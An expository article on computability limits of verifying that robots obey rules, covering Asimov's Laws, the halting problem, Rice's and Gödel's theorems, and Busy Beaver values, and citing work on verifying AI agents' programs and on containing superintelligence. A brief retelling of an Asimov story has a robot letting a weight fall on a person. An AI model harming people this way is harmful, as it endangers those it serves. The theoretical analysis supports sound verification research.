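# Can a rule-following robot be guaranteed to obey its rules? Computability, incompleteness and the limits of formal guarantees

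## What would it mean to guarantee that a robot obeys its rules?

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules for fictional robots that the American writer Isaac Asimov first stated together in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second requires it to obey human orders, except those that conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Asimov had tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its maker, and he preferred to think of robots as engineered products. In a 1980 essay quoted by the news service Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should "meet certain safety standards as any other machine should".

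In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool and later find it circling the pool. Something near the pool endangers the robot, and its makers had given it an unusually strong Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. The engineers had given the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, had only a weak effect. Speedy retreats when it gets close to the pool, where self-protection is the stronger tendency, and turns back once it is far enough away for the order to outweigh the danger. It circles at the distance where the two tendencies balance. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, compares the deadlock to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay. One of the men breaks the circle by walking into danger himself, which brings into play the First Law's requirement to protect humans.

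Clarke treated the stories as a thought experiment and asked whether rules of this kind could reliably control real machines. He found many obstacles. A robot would need workable definitions of "human" and "harm", and enough judgement to weigh a likely small injury against an unlikely large one. The stories also rely on laws that Asimov never listed, such as one forbidding a robot to act unless the Laws govern its actions. Once Clarke had written out several of these, the list was no longer simple. He concluded that some of the weaknesses are probably inherent in any set of laws for robots.

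Clarke also considered how a robot's compliance would be audited. A novelist can simply declare that the Laws are built into the robot's brain, and in Asimov's first robot story harm to a human is "a mathematical impossibility". Clarke pointed out that for this to be true, the robot would need a controller that detects every potential breach and then reports it or immobilises the machine. He suspected that such a controller might strain the underlying science as well as the technology.

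The philosopher Zebrowski (2021), in *Artificial instinct*, is harsher, and calls the Laws "completely untenable" as a starting point for the ethics of robots. Zebrowski argues that nobody can lay down such laws in advance because, like the great systems of moral philosophy, they lead to verdicts that seem plainly wrong when applied strictly. Zebrowski would rather begin from the robot stories of the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, but the criticism of the Laws is Zebrowski's own. In the lines the article quotes, Lem criticizes the attempt to copy the human mind in a computer, and he thought that programmers should have simulated "artificial instinct" first.

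Much of this criticism concerns what the rules should say. Suppose engineers have decided that a hospital delivery robot must never unlock its medicine drawer unless a nurse's badge is in the reader. Once they have defined what counts as a badge and as unlocking, this rule is a specification, the exact statement against which someone will check the program. Whether anyone can guarantee that the robot obeys it is a separate, mathematical question. A thousand shifts without incident are good evidence that it will, but a guarantee must also cover shifts that nobody has tried.

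### The terms

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that can be carried out mechanically. A very short example is "If the front sensor reads less than 40 centimetres, stop; otherwise drive on."

The standard mathematical model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which table entry applies. That entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move one cell, and the next state. The machine stops when the table has no matching entry. The hospital robot can be modeled as a Turing machine whose table is the control program and whose tape holds the sensor readings and the commands it writes for the wheels and the lock.

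A function is recursive, or computable, if some Turing machine can compute it. For example, the function that takes a floor plan and returns the shortest route from the pharmacy to a ward is recursive. Programmers also call a procedure recursive if it calls itself, but that meaning isn't used here. A control program can compute a recursive function without containing any procedure that calls itself.

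A yes-or-no question is decidable when some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a shift log contains an unlocking without a badge by reading the log to the end. The algorithm may take a very long time, but it must finish. Decidability concerns a whole family of cases. A question about one particular robot is always trivially decidable, because either the algorithm that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which. A proof that a question is undecidable therefore leaves open whether engineers can answer it for a particular robot.

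A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". One example is whether a given control program, run on a given recording of sensor readings, will ever unlock the drawer without a badge. If an inspector runs the program and it wrongly unlocks the drawer at step 9,000, the answer is "yes", and the number 9,000 is a certificate that anyone else can check by running the program that far. If the program never does so, the inspector may watch forever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a preprint about checking programs that an AI system submits, calls such questions "confirmable" and compares them to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings. When a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because the inspector can alternate between the two searches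 step by step, and one of them must end.

A formal system is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs can be checked mechanically. For the hospital robot, the axioms might describe what each program instruction does and how the lock responds to each command. A proof that the drawer stays locked is a finite list of lines, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, require the system to be consistent, because an inconsistent one can prove any statement. They also require it to be fixed before anyone picks the statement to prove, since otherwise an engineer could add "this robot is safe" as an axiom and prove it in one line.

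A verifier is sound if it never approves a program that breaks the rule, and complete if it approves every program that keeps it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every hospital robot's program is sound and one that approves every program is complete. Logicians use the same terms for formal systems. A sound system proves only true statements. A system is complete, in the sense used in Gödel's incompleteness theorems, if for every statement in its language it proves either the statement or its negation.

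### Four tasks under one name

"Checking that a robot follows its rules" can mean any of four different tasks, and people often apply a conclusion about one task to another.

The narrowest task is to forecast a single run of one robot, such as Tuesday's night shift, from a given program and starting position. A forecaster who knows the program and every future sensor reading can work through the next thousand steps one by one. The sensor readings are usually the hardest part to know in advance, because they depend on people, doors and lifts. Even if they are all known, the forecast covers only those thousand steps, so a correct forecast for Tuesday doesn't establish what the robot will do on Wednesday.

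Verification means checking from the program text, before the robot enters service, whether the program keeps the rule on every input for as long as it runs. This is not always harder than forecasting what the robot will do. If the only instruction that unlocks the drawer comes directly after a test for the badge, and nothing can change the badge reading in between, a short inspection shows that the program keeps the rule on all inputs. The inspector can establish this without being able to predict where the robot will be at midnight.

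A robot that checks its own next action has only its own sensor data, must finish before the moment for acting has passed, and must judge effects in the world as well as steps in a program. Pérez-Acle likens the foresight that the First Law demands to the work of a gatekeeper who judges a program from its text. The comparison is limited because the gatekeeper in his model has unlimited time and an exact rule. Clarke describes the shortage of time as a separate kind of deadlock, in which a robot that pauses to collect more data may find a better way to save someone or may be too late. A lack of knowledge is just as serious. In one story that Clarke cites, a man tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and the drinker dies of poison although neither robot knowingly did any harm.

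The remaining job is to prove compliance from axioms, producing a finite document that a sceptic can check line by line. Kang and Kim explain that only a derivation can cover an unlimited set of cases, because a test settles only the case tested. A complete verifier must approve every compliant program that anyone submits, whereas an engineer with a single program to prove can work on it for years or rewrite it until the proof becomes easy. However, a program may keep its rule even though the chosen axioms are too weak to prove it, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that this is true of some programs. A proof is also only as good as its axioms. If they describe a lock that stays shut without power, but the real lock springs open when the battery dies, the drawer will open even though the proof is valid.

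These difficulties remain even when the robot is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always produce the same next step. Every program in Pérez-Acle's study is deterministic, and his gatekeeper still faces the difficulty even though it knows the rule, may read the code and may run it for as long as it likes. One of his examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, tests whether each is the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it ever finds one that is not. Each step is simple, but the program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have failed to prove or refute that conjecture since 1742. They know of no exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so every practical test finds no violation.

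Determinism lets an investigator replay exactly any run whose inputs were recorded, but it provides no short cut for establishing that a run will never end. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle the question for this one program, but the difficulty extends to programs in general. The general question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input is called the halting problem.

### Prohibitions and duties

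The drawer rule is a safety rule: something must never happen, so that one finite record, here the log of a single wrongful unlocking, can prove a violation. The hospital will want a second rule as well, that the robot eventually delivers every dose a nurse requests. This is a response rule, a rule that something must eventually happen. Pérez-Acle writes the two kinds as formulas. Let $B(p,t)$ mean that program $p$ has done the forbidden thing within $t$ steps, and let $A(p,n,t)$ mean that it has properly answered request $n$ within $t$ steps. Then

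$$\text{safety: } \forall t\ \neg B(p,t) \qquad\qquad \text{response: } \forall n\ \exists t\ A(p,n,t)$$

In words, the program never does the forbidden thing, and it eventually answers each request.

The extra "there is" in the response rule changes what an observer can learn. An observer will eventually see any breach of a safety rule, but can never confirm that a program will always comply. Under a response rule, an observer cannot even confirm a breach, because a dose that has not arrived by now may arrive in the next minute. Completed deliveries, however many, do not guarantee that the next request will be met. Pérez-Acle proves that no cleverer method removes these limits for all programs: violations of a safety rule are semi-decidable and compliance is not, while for response rules neither is. Speedy's circling breaks a response rule, so a log of the robot's movements never shows an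 injury or a refusal, only an order that is still outstanding.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule. "Deliver every dose within twenty minutes" is a safety rule because, if a dose is late, the log contains proof of the violation as soon as the twenty minutes have passed.

Asimov's First Law combines a prohibition on injuring people with a duty to protect them, which comes from its clause on inaction. Without the duty, obedience would be easy to guarantee, because a robot that never moves injures nobody. Asimov tried out the shortened law in a story that Clarke discusses. Robots kept "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless exposure to gamma rays, so officials obtained robots that were unable to injure people but did not have to protect them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then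 let it fall.

Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* illustrates a problem with this duty using a robot whose elderly user wants to take a steep walk. If the robot doesn't intervene and the user falls, it breaks the inaction clause, but if it does intervene, it overrides a competent adult's decision.

Pérez-Acle classifies the inaction clause as a response duty and notes that such a duty is harder to certify than any prohibition. This classification fits if the clause means that the robot must eventually help everyone in danger. An engineer could also write the clause as a ban on allowing harm that the robot could have prevented. An injury in the log would then prove a violation, provided the log also contained proof that the robot could have prevented it.

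## What did Turing, Rice and Gödel prove about machines that follow rules?

In general, proving that a program never does something forbidden is at least as hard as proving that a program never stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, and the main limits on checking robots follow from that fact. The logician Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also follows from it, although Gödel published the theorem in 1931, five years before Turing described his machines.

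### Why no algorithm solves the halting problem

The usual proof treats a program's text as data. One program can take another program's text as input, as a compiler does, and it can even take its own. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the most familiar modern form of the argument, which runs as follows.

1. Suppose someone has written a checker $H$. Given any program $p$ and any input $x$, it always finishes and correctly reports whether $p$ would stop on $x$.
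2. Write a new program $Q$ that takes the text of a program $p$ as input. $Q$ uses $H$ as a subroutine to find out whether $p$ would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If $H$ reports that $p$ would stop, $Q$ goes into an endless loop. If $H$ reports that $p$ would run forever, $Q$ stops at once.
4. Run $Q$ on its own text. If $Q$ stops, then $H$ had reported that it would run forever. If $Q$ runs forever, then $H$ had reported that it would stop. $H$ is wrong in both cases.

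The argument uses only two facts about $H$, that it always finishes and that it is always right, so no such checker can exist.

The proof also shows where any particular checker fails. Suppose $H$ simulates $p$ for a million steps and reports "runs forever" if $p$ is still going. When the matching $Q$ runs on its own text, the simulated run is still going after a million steps, so $H$ reports "runs forever" and $Q$ then stops. Raising the limit to a billion gives a new checker, which fails on a new $Q$.

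Halting is semi-decidable, because if a program ever halts, running it will eventually show that. If running forever were also semi-decidable, the halting problem would be decidable, which it is not.

A program can run forever without entering a repeating cycle, so an inspector cannot recognise every endless run by looking for a cycle. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, and prints a digit for each new pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are only finitely many, the program will print a last digit and then search forever through larger and larger numbers without repeating itself.

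Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the halting result, does not contain the word "halt". Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. Among other things, he proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. The American logician Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential halting argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing and halting questions translate easily into each other.

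Turing's own question, whether a program ever prints a given symbol, applies more directly to robots. Suppose the hospital robot's control program prints a special symbol on its tape each time it unlocks the medicine drawer without a badge. Then the robot breaks the drawer rule if and only if the program prints that symbol.

### From stopping to breaking a rule

Take any Turing machine $M$ and any input $w$. An engineer can mechanically turn them into a control program $R$ for the hospital robot:

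> Simulate $M$ on $w$ inside the computer, without moving the wheels or touching the lock. If the simulation stops, unlock the medicine drawer without a badge.

$R$ does not unlock the drawer in any other circumstances, so

$$R \text{ obeys the drawer rule} \iff M \text{ never stops on } w.$$

Suppose a verifier always finishes and is both sound and complete. We could then find out whether $M$ stops on $w$ by writing $R$ and submitting it to the verifier. That would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier can exist. Mathematicians call this kind of translation a reduction. Pérez-Acle takes this one from Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent machine.

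$R$ could look normal in use, running one step of the simulation each second and delivering medicine the rest of the time. We could not then learn from years of good service whether the drawer will ever open.

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same difficulty affects not just the drawer rule but every semantic property, meaning a property of what a program does rather than how it is written. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none has. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to safety. If at least one possible behaviour counts as safe and at least one as unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves safely.

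The proof needs only a small change to $R$, and *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) sketches it in much this way. We can assume that an idle program, which runs forever and does nothing, lacks the property in question. If it has the property, we work with the opposite property instead, since a method that decides one also decides the other. Because the property is not trivial, some program $T$ has it. From $M$ and $w$, we write a program that silently simulates $M$ on $w$ and, if the simulation stops, behaves exactly like $T$ from then on. This new program has the property if $M$ stops, because it then behaves like $T$, and lacks it if $M$ never stops, because it then does nothing forever. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide whether $M$ stops on $w$.

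Rice's theorem covers only the function a program computes, meaning the answer it returns for each input. A robot also acts while its program is running, and often the program never returns a final answer. Pérez-Acle proves a version of the theorem for any rule that depends only on a program's visible actions.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. An inspector can likewise search the hospital robot's program for an unlock instruction. If there is none, and nothing else controls the lock, the robot cannot unlock the drawer. Finding one does not prove that the robot would unlock the drawer without checking for a badge, because the program may make that check first or never reach the instruction. No algorithm can decide for every program whether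 it reaches a given instruction. Rice's theorem also does not cover rules about a fixed number of steps, such as what the robot does in its first hour, although checking them has its own difficulties.

### What an observer can confirm

An undecidable question can still be semi-decidable, so Rice's theorem leaves open how much an observer could confirm given unlimited time. Pérez-Acle answers this for safety rules, response rules and confidentiality rules. A confidentiality rule requires that what a program publishes does not depend on a secret. For example, the robot's corridor display might have to show the same sequence of messages whether or not the patient in a certain room has an infection.

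| Kind of rule | Can one method confirm every violation? | Can one method confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never do the forbidden thing | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same messages whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

No method can confirm, for every program that obeys a safety rule, that it does so. Such a method would have to confirm this for the program $R$ whenever $M$ never stops, and no method can do that for every $M$.

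For response rules, the example is a robot that simulates $M$ for $n$ steps when it receives request number $n$, and delivers the dose only if $M$ is still running. If $M$ never stops, the robot answers every request. If $M$ stops at step 500, the robot fails on request 500 and all later ones. Confirming that the robot complies therefore means confirming that $M$ never stops. Violations are no easier to confirm. A second robot responds to any request by simulating $M$ until it stops, and only then delivers the dose, so it breaks the response rule exactly when $M$ never stops.

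Confidentiality needs a similar pair of programs. In the first, a display shows the secret only after a simulation of $M$ stops, so it keeps the secret exactly when $M$ never stops. The second program shows why nobody can confirm every leak either. Its display shows "ready" at once if the patient is healthy, but only after a simulation of $M$ stops if the patient has an infection. When $M$ stops, the display shows the same message in both cases, which counts as compliance because the observer in Pérez-Acle's model sees the order of the messages but not their timing. When $M$ never stops, the display stays blank for the infected patient, which leaks the secret. An observer looking at the blank display cannot tell whether the message is late or will never come. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as two runs whose first messages differ, but no method can confirm them all.

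Pérez-Acle also proves a general test for rules about visible behaviour. Roughly, an observer can confirm compliance if an algorithm can list finite records of behaviour such that a program complies exactly when its behaviour extends one of them. The rule "send a start-up report before first moving" passes because once a record shows the report coming first, nothing the robot does later can change that. The drawer rule and the delivery rule fail because no finite record establishes compliance with either.

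The idle program shows that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Any rule that some programs keep and others break must count the idle program as either compliant or in breach. It complies with the drawer rule, for example, but breaches the delivery rule. In either case, nobody can confirm every member of the group it belongs to, because a program that has done nothing so far may be about to act.

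### The program that a sound rulebook must omit

The reduction shows that a sound verifier misses some compliant programs, without identifying them. Pérez-Acle gives an explicit example for each verifier. He considers a finite rulebook that backs every approval with a certificate, which is evidence, such as a formal proof, that a fixed procedure can check in finite time. The search for a certificate, however, may never end.

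Given such a rulebook, consider the following program $D$:

> Go through all possible certificates in order. If one certifies that this program obeys the drawer rule, unlock the drawer without a badge.

A program can refer to its own text in this way. Kleene proved in his recursion theorem that such a program can be constructed in any general-purpose programming language.

Suppose the rulebook certifies $D$. Then $D$ eventually finds the certificate and unlocks the drawer, which breaks the rule, so the rulebook is not sound. A sound rulebook therefore contains no certificate for $D$. In that case $D$ searches forever and the drawer stays shut, so $D$ complies with the rule even though the rulebook does not certify it.

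$D$ is also not much longer than the rulebook. It consists of the checking procedure plus a fixed amount of text for the search and the self-reference, so a rulebook with a checker of $n$ bits omits a compliant program of about $n$ bits. Pérez-Acle built $D$ for four simple sound checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each omitted program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. None of the checkers certified its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps. The run only illustrates the argument, which establishes that the programs will never perform that action.

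An engineer who accepts the argument can add $D$ to the rulebook as a special entry. The enlarged rulebook is still sound, so the same argument produces another compliant program that it omits. No finite number of such additions will make the rulebook complete. If a sound rulebook omitted only finitely many compliant programs, adding them all would make it both sound and complete, which the asymmetry result rules out.

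Pérez-Acle claims the same result for response rules, but his proof needs a small repair. His program searches without limit for a certificate of itself before it answers, so it would never answer, which breaks the rule. It should instead check only the first $n$ certificates on request number $n$, then hang if it finds one for itself and answer otherwise. With that change, a sound rulebook never certifies the program, even though the program answers every request.

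### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is a rulebook of this kind, with proofs as certificates. To apply the same reasoning to it, one needs a way to write "program $p$ stops on input $x$" in the language of the system. Ordinary arithmetic is enough. A run that stops is a finite list of configurations, each recording the tape, the state and the position of the head, and a single number can encode the whole list. Checking that every configuration follows from the one before is then a calculation. The university handout *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* describes a formula that does this using only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical symbols. In outline, the statement has the form

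$$\exists y\ A(p,x,y),$$

where $A(p,x,y)$ means that $y$ encodes a complete run of $p$ on $x$ that ends. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) shows that a suitable system proves this statement exactly when the program stops.

By Gödel's first theorem, a sound formal system that can express enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. The blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* derives this in a few lines from the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose that a sound and complete formal system can express statements about whether programs stop. To find out whether a given program stops, one could list all possible proofs in order and check each one. Completeness ensures that the list contains either a proof that the program stops or a proof that it does not, and soundness ensures that the proof's conclusion is true. This search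 would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

If a program stops, its finite run can serve as a proof, so the system proves every true statement of the form "$p$ stops on $x$". The only truths about stopping that it cannot prove are some of the form "$p$ never stops on $x$". For the drawer rule, this means that the system can prove every violation, but there are compliant programs that it cannot prove compliant.

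*Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) gives a specific example of an unprovable truth. Let $F$ be a formal system, and let $P$ be a program that searches for a proof in $F$ that $P$ never stops, and stops if it finds one. $P$ is Pérez-Acle's program $D$, except that it stops where $D$ unlocks the drawer. If $F$ proved that $P$ never stops, $P$ would find the proof and stop. $F$ could then also prove that $P$ stops, by writing out the run, and would contradict itself. So if $F$ is consistent, it contains no such proof, $P$ searches forever, and "$P$ never stops" is a true statement that $F$ cannot prove.

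The theorem also requires that $F$ cannot prove the false statement that $P$ stops. Soundness guarantees this, but consistency alone is not enough, because a system can prove a false statement without contradicting itself. Gödel's original proof therefore assumed somewhat more than consistency. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption. Oberhoff translates his method into a program that searches for proofs that it stops or that it doesn't, then does the opposite of what the shortest one concludes. Either proof would make $F$ inconsistent, so a consistent $F$ contains neither.

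The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. We showed above that if $F$ is consistent, then $P$ never stops. That argument is elementary enough to carry out in $F$, so $F$ proves this implication. If $F$ could also prove its own consistency, it would prove that $P$ never stops, but a consistent $F$ has no such proof. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) similarly derives both theorems from facts about programs, along with Löb's theorem, which matters for machines that reason about their own proofs.

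The second theorem also explains why the rulebook cannot certify that $D$ is safe, even though people can see this by a short argument. The argument assumes that the rulebook is sound. If the rulebook is a formal system, that assumption implies that it is consistent, which the rulebook cannot prove.

### Two robots whose safety is a mathematical question

Suppose the hospital robot runs the Goldbach program described earlier, testing one even number each night and unlocking the drawer if it finds an exception. Pérez-Acle tested a version of this program for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every test. As a control, he ran a program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the test caught the violation at step 1,001. Testing therefore detects violations of this kind if they occur before the test ends.

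Nobody knows whether the usual axioms of arithmetic settle Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, though, some even number is an exception, and a finite calculation with that number proves that the robot will break its rule, as the asymmetry result would suggest. So if someone showed that the axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, it would have to be true and the robot would be safe.

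Each night, a second robot checks the next possible proof from the axioms used to certify it, and it unlocks the drawer if it finds a proof that $0 = 1$. It obeys its rule exactly when the axioms are consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms cannot prove that it obeys. Inconsistent axioms can, because they prove every statement, but then the robot will eventually find a proof that $0 = 1$ and unlock the drawer.

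No one has proved that the Goldbach robot is safe, but someone might do so tomorrow. With the second robot, mathematicians already know that the chosen axioms can't yield a trustworthy proof of safety. They may still have excellent grounds for calling it safe. If the robot searches for contradictions in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, an engineer who trusts set theory can certify it, because the usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the robot searches for contradictions in set theory instead, the engineer needs a still stronger axiom to prove it safe. Each stronger system requires the engineer to trust a larger set of assumptions.

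### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different argument to reach a similar-sounding limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. In Hasan's notation, $x$ is a record of a single interaction, containing what a system observed, what it did and the policy it was supposed to follow. $P(x)$ is the statement that the action complied with the policy.

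His theorem says that for any sound formal system $T$ there is a limit beyond which $T$ proves no statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

Suppose $T$ did prove such statements for arbitrarily large $n$. Given $n$, a program could search the proofs in $T$ until it found one showing that $K(x)$ is greater than $n$ for a specific $x$, then print that $x$. The program consists of a fixed text plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log n$ bits to write down. For large $n$ the program is far shorter than $n$ bits, so $K(x)$ is less than $n$. This is a contradiction, because $T$ is sound and proved that $K(x)$ is greater than $n$.

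Hasan's theorem shows that $T$ cannot prove compliance and high complexity together. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that the claim about complexity is unprovable by itself. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant records above a given complexity, but this does not follow, because the proof does not rule out $T$ proving $P(x)$ alone. For example, if a record contains a camera image, a speed command and a policy that caps the speed, a checker can certify it by comparing the commanded speed with the cap, even if the image is impossible to compress.

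Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. That may be good engineering, but his theorem doesn't support it. He defines verification as the existence of a proof of $P(x)$ in $T$, so if $T$ had no such proof, there would be nothing to attach. Pérez-Acle's result about $D$ is a valid limit that relates the size of a rulebook to the size of what it omits. But it concerns programs that may run forever, whereas a record of one interaction is finite, and an inspector can often check it by reading.

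### What does not follow from the theorems

The theorems show that no single method works for all programs, but they don't identify a program that defeats all methods. $D$, for example, depends on the rulebook it was written against, and an engineer can cover it by adding a single entry. A verifier that can answer "don't know" can be sound and still approve many useful programs. It can keep improving as people add proofs and axioms, although it will never be complete.

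Engineers rarely face the task that the theorems rule out, because a hospital has one robot to check and its supplier can choose a control program that is easy to verify. Gumbau Mezquita describes safety and generality as in structural tension, but he too accepts that his results don't rule out verifying one fixed system. He goes further in the part of his thesis about systems that rewrite themselves.

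The theorems also don't establish how often trouble will arise. Pérez-Acle states that his results neither show that deployed AI agents fail nor give a probability of harm. If a verifier fails to approve a program, that is not evidence that the program is dangerous, since it may be one of the compliant programs that the verifier misses.

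## How simple can a set of rules be and still defy prediction?

Two rules are enough to make a program hard to predict. It doesn't have to be as elaborate as the program that a sound rulebook must omit, which contains a proof checker.

### Langton's ant

In 1986 the American computer scientist Christopher Langton described a walker, now known as Langton's ant, that moves over an endless grid of white and black squares. It obeys two rules:

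- On a white square, turn right, paint the square black and step forward.
- On a black square, turn left, paint the square white and step forward.

Suppose every square is white and the ant starts at (0, 0), facing north. The first number is how far east a square is from the start, and the second is how far north.

| Step | Square | Colour found | Heading after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | white | east |
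| 2 | (1, 0) | white | south |
| 3 | (1, −1) | white | west |
| 4 | (0, −1) | white | north |
| 5 | (0, 0) | black | west |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | white | north |
| 7 | (−1, 1) | white | east |
| 8 | (0, 1) | white | south |
| 9 | (0, 0) | white | west |
| 10 | (−1, 0) | black | south |

In its first four steps, the ant paints a two-by-two block and returns to its starting square, which is now black. From then on, its path depends on what it has already painted. It makes some fairly regular patterns at first, then wanders without visible order until roughly step 10,000. After that, it repeats a 104-step cycle that shifts it two squares diagonally each time and leaves a regular trail that enthusiasts call a highway.

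Running the ant on an all-white grid is enough to determine its future. Once the cycle repeats onto untouched white squares, nothing ahead can disturb it, so it goes on forever. People have also tried many starting patterns with a finite number of black squares, and the ant has always ended up building a highway, but nobody has proved that it must.

Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved in 1992 that the ant never stays within a bounded region, whatever the starting pattern. The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. Each move also takes it between dark and light squares of an imagined chessboard, so it enters any given square either always horizontally or always vertically. Suppose it did stay in a bounded region. It would visit some squares infinitely often, and eventually it would visit only those. The top row of that set has a rightmost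 square. If the ant enters this square horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn. Each visit changes the square's colour, so on the next visit it turns left and goes up, out of the set. If it enters vertically, it must come from below and leave to the left, and on the next visit the changed colour sends it right, which also takes it out of the set and contradicts the assumption.

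A theorem can therefore cover every starting pattern even though nobody can foresee the path in detail. But some questions about the ant's long-run behaviour are undecidable, because with suitable infinite patterns the ant can simulate any Turing machine. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant* (2002), Anahí Gajardo, Andrés Moreira and Eric Goles showed how to lay out black squares so that the ant's path computes any logic circuit. The complexity comes from the starting pattern, since the two rules stay the same throughout. A robot with a short list of rules can likewise be hard to predict, because its surroundings can act as part of the program.

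### Where the hard cases begin

The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives a way to measure how small a hard case can be. It concerns Turing machines that use two symbols, 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of zeros. $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any such machine with $n$ states takes before halting. In principle, one could find it by listing all the machines, discarding those that never halt, and recording how long each of the others runs (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The difficulty is knowing which to discard. No algorithm computes $S(n)$ for every $n$, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem for these machines. Anyone could run an $n$-state machine for $S(n)$ steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never halt.

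Mathematicians had found the first four values, 1, 6, 21 and 107, by 1983. Six years later Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. This is its complete rule table, in which "1RB" means "write 1, move right and go to state B":

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
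| E | halt | 0LA |

Showing that no five-state machine halts later required proving that every machine still running at that point runs forever. An online collaboration of mostly non-academic contributors did this in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof. Each of the ten table entries can be filled in 21 ways, which gives about 16.7 trillion machines. Removing duplicates and ignoring entries that a machine never uses reduced this to 181,385,789. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the result for all of them.

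Most of the work went into deciders, algorithms that each determine whether the machines in a large family halt. A typical decider looks for a set of configurations that includes the machine's starting configuration but no halting configuration, and from which no step leads outside the set. If such a set exists, the machine can never halt, and proving this doesn't require knowing exactly which configurations it visits. An inspector could use the same idea to show that a robot never reaches a forbidden state.

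The deciders left 13 machines unresolved, and each needed its own proof. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps, far too many to check step by step. The proof for another took almost 7,000 lines of Coq. The full proof settles whether each machine with five states or fewer halts when started on a blank tape.

At six states, such problems appear. Contributors isolated a machine called Antihydra in 2024 and found that its fate depends on a simple-looking sequence. Start with 8 and repeatedly apply

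$$H(x) = \begin{cases} 3x/2 & \text{if } x \text{ is even} \\ (3x-1)/2 & \text{if } x \text{ is odd.} \end{cases}$$

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turned up like heads and tails, their ratio would approach one to one, and such an excess of odd numbers would become less and less likely as the sequence went on. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate of about $5 \times 10^{-224394395}$ for the chance that the machine ever halts. That is overwhelming evidence by everyday standards, but it is not a proof, because the estimate treats a fixed sequence as random. Similar models have predicted with certainty that a machine would halt when mathematicians had proved that it would not. The sequence also resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture,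 a notoriously hard problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd.

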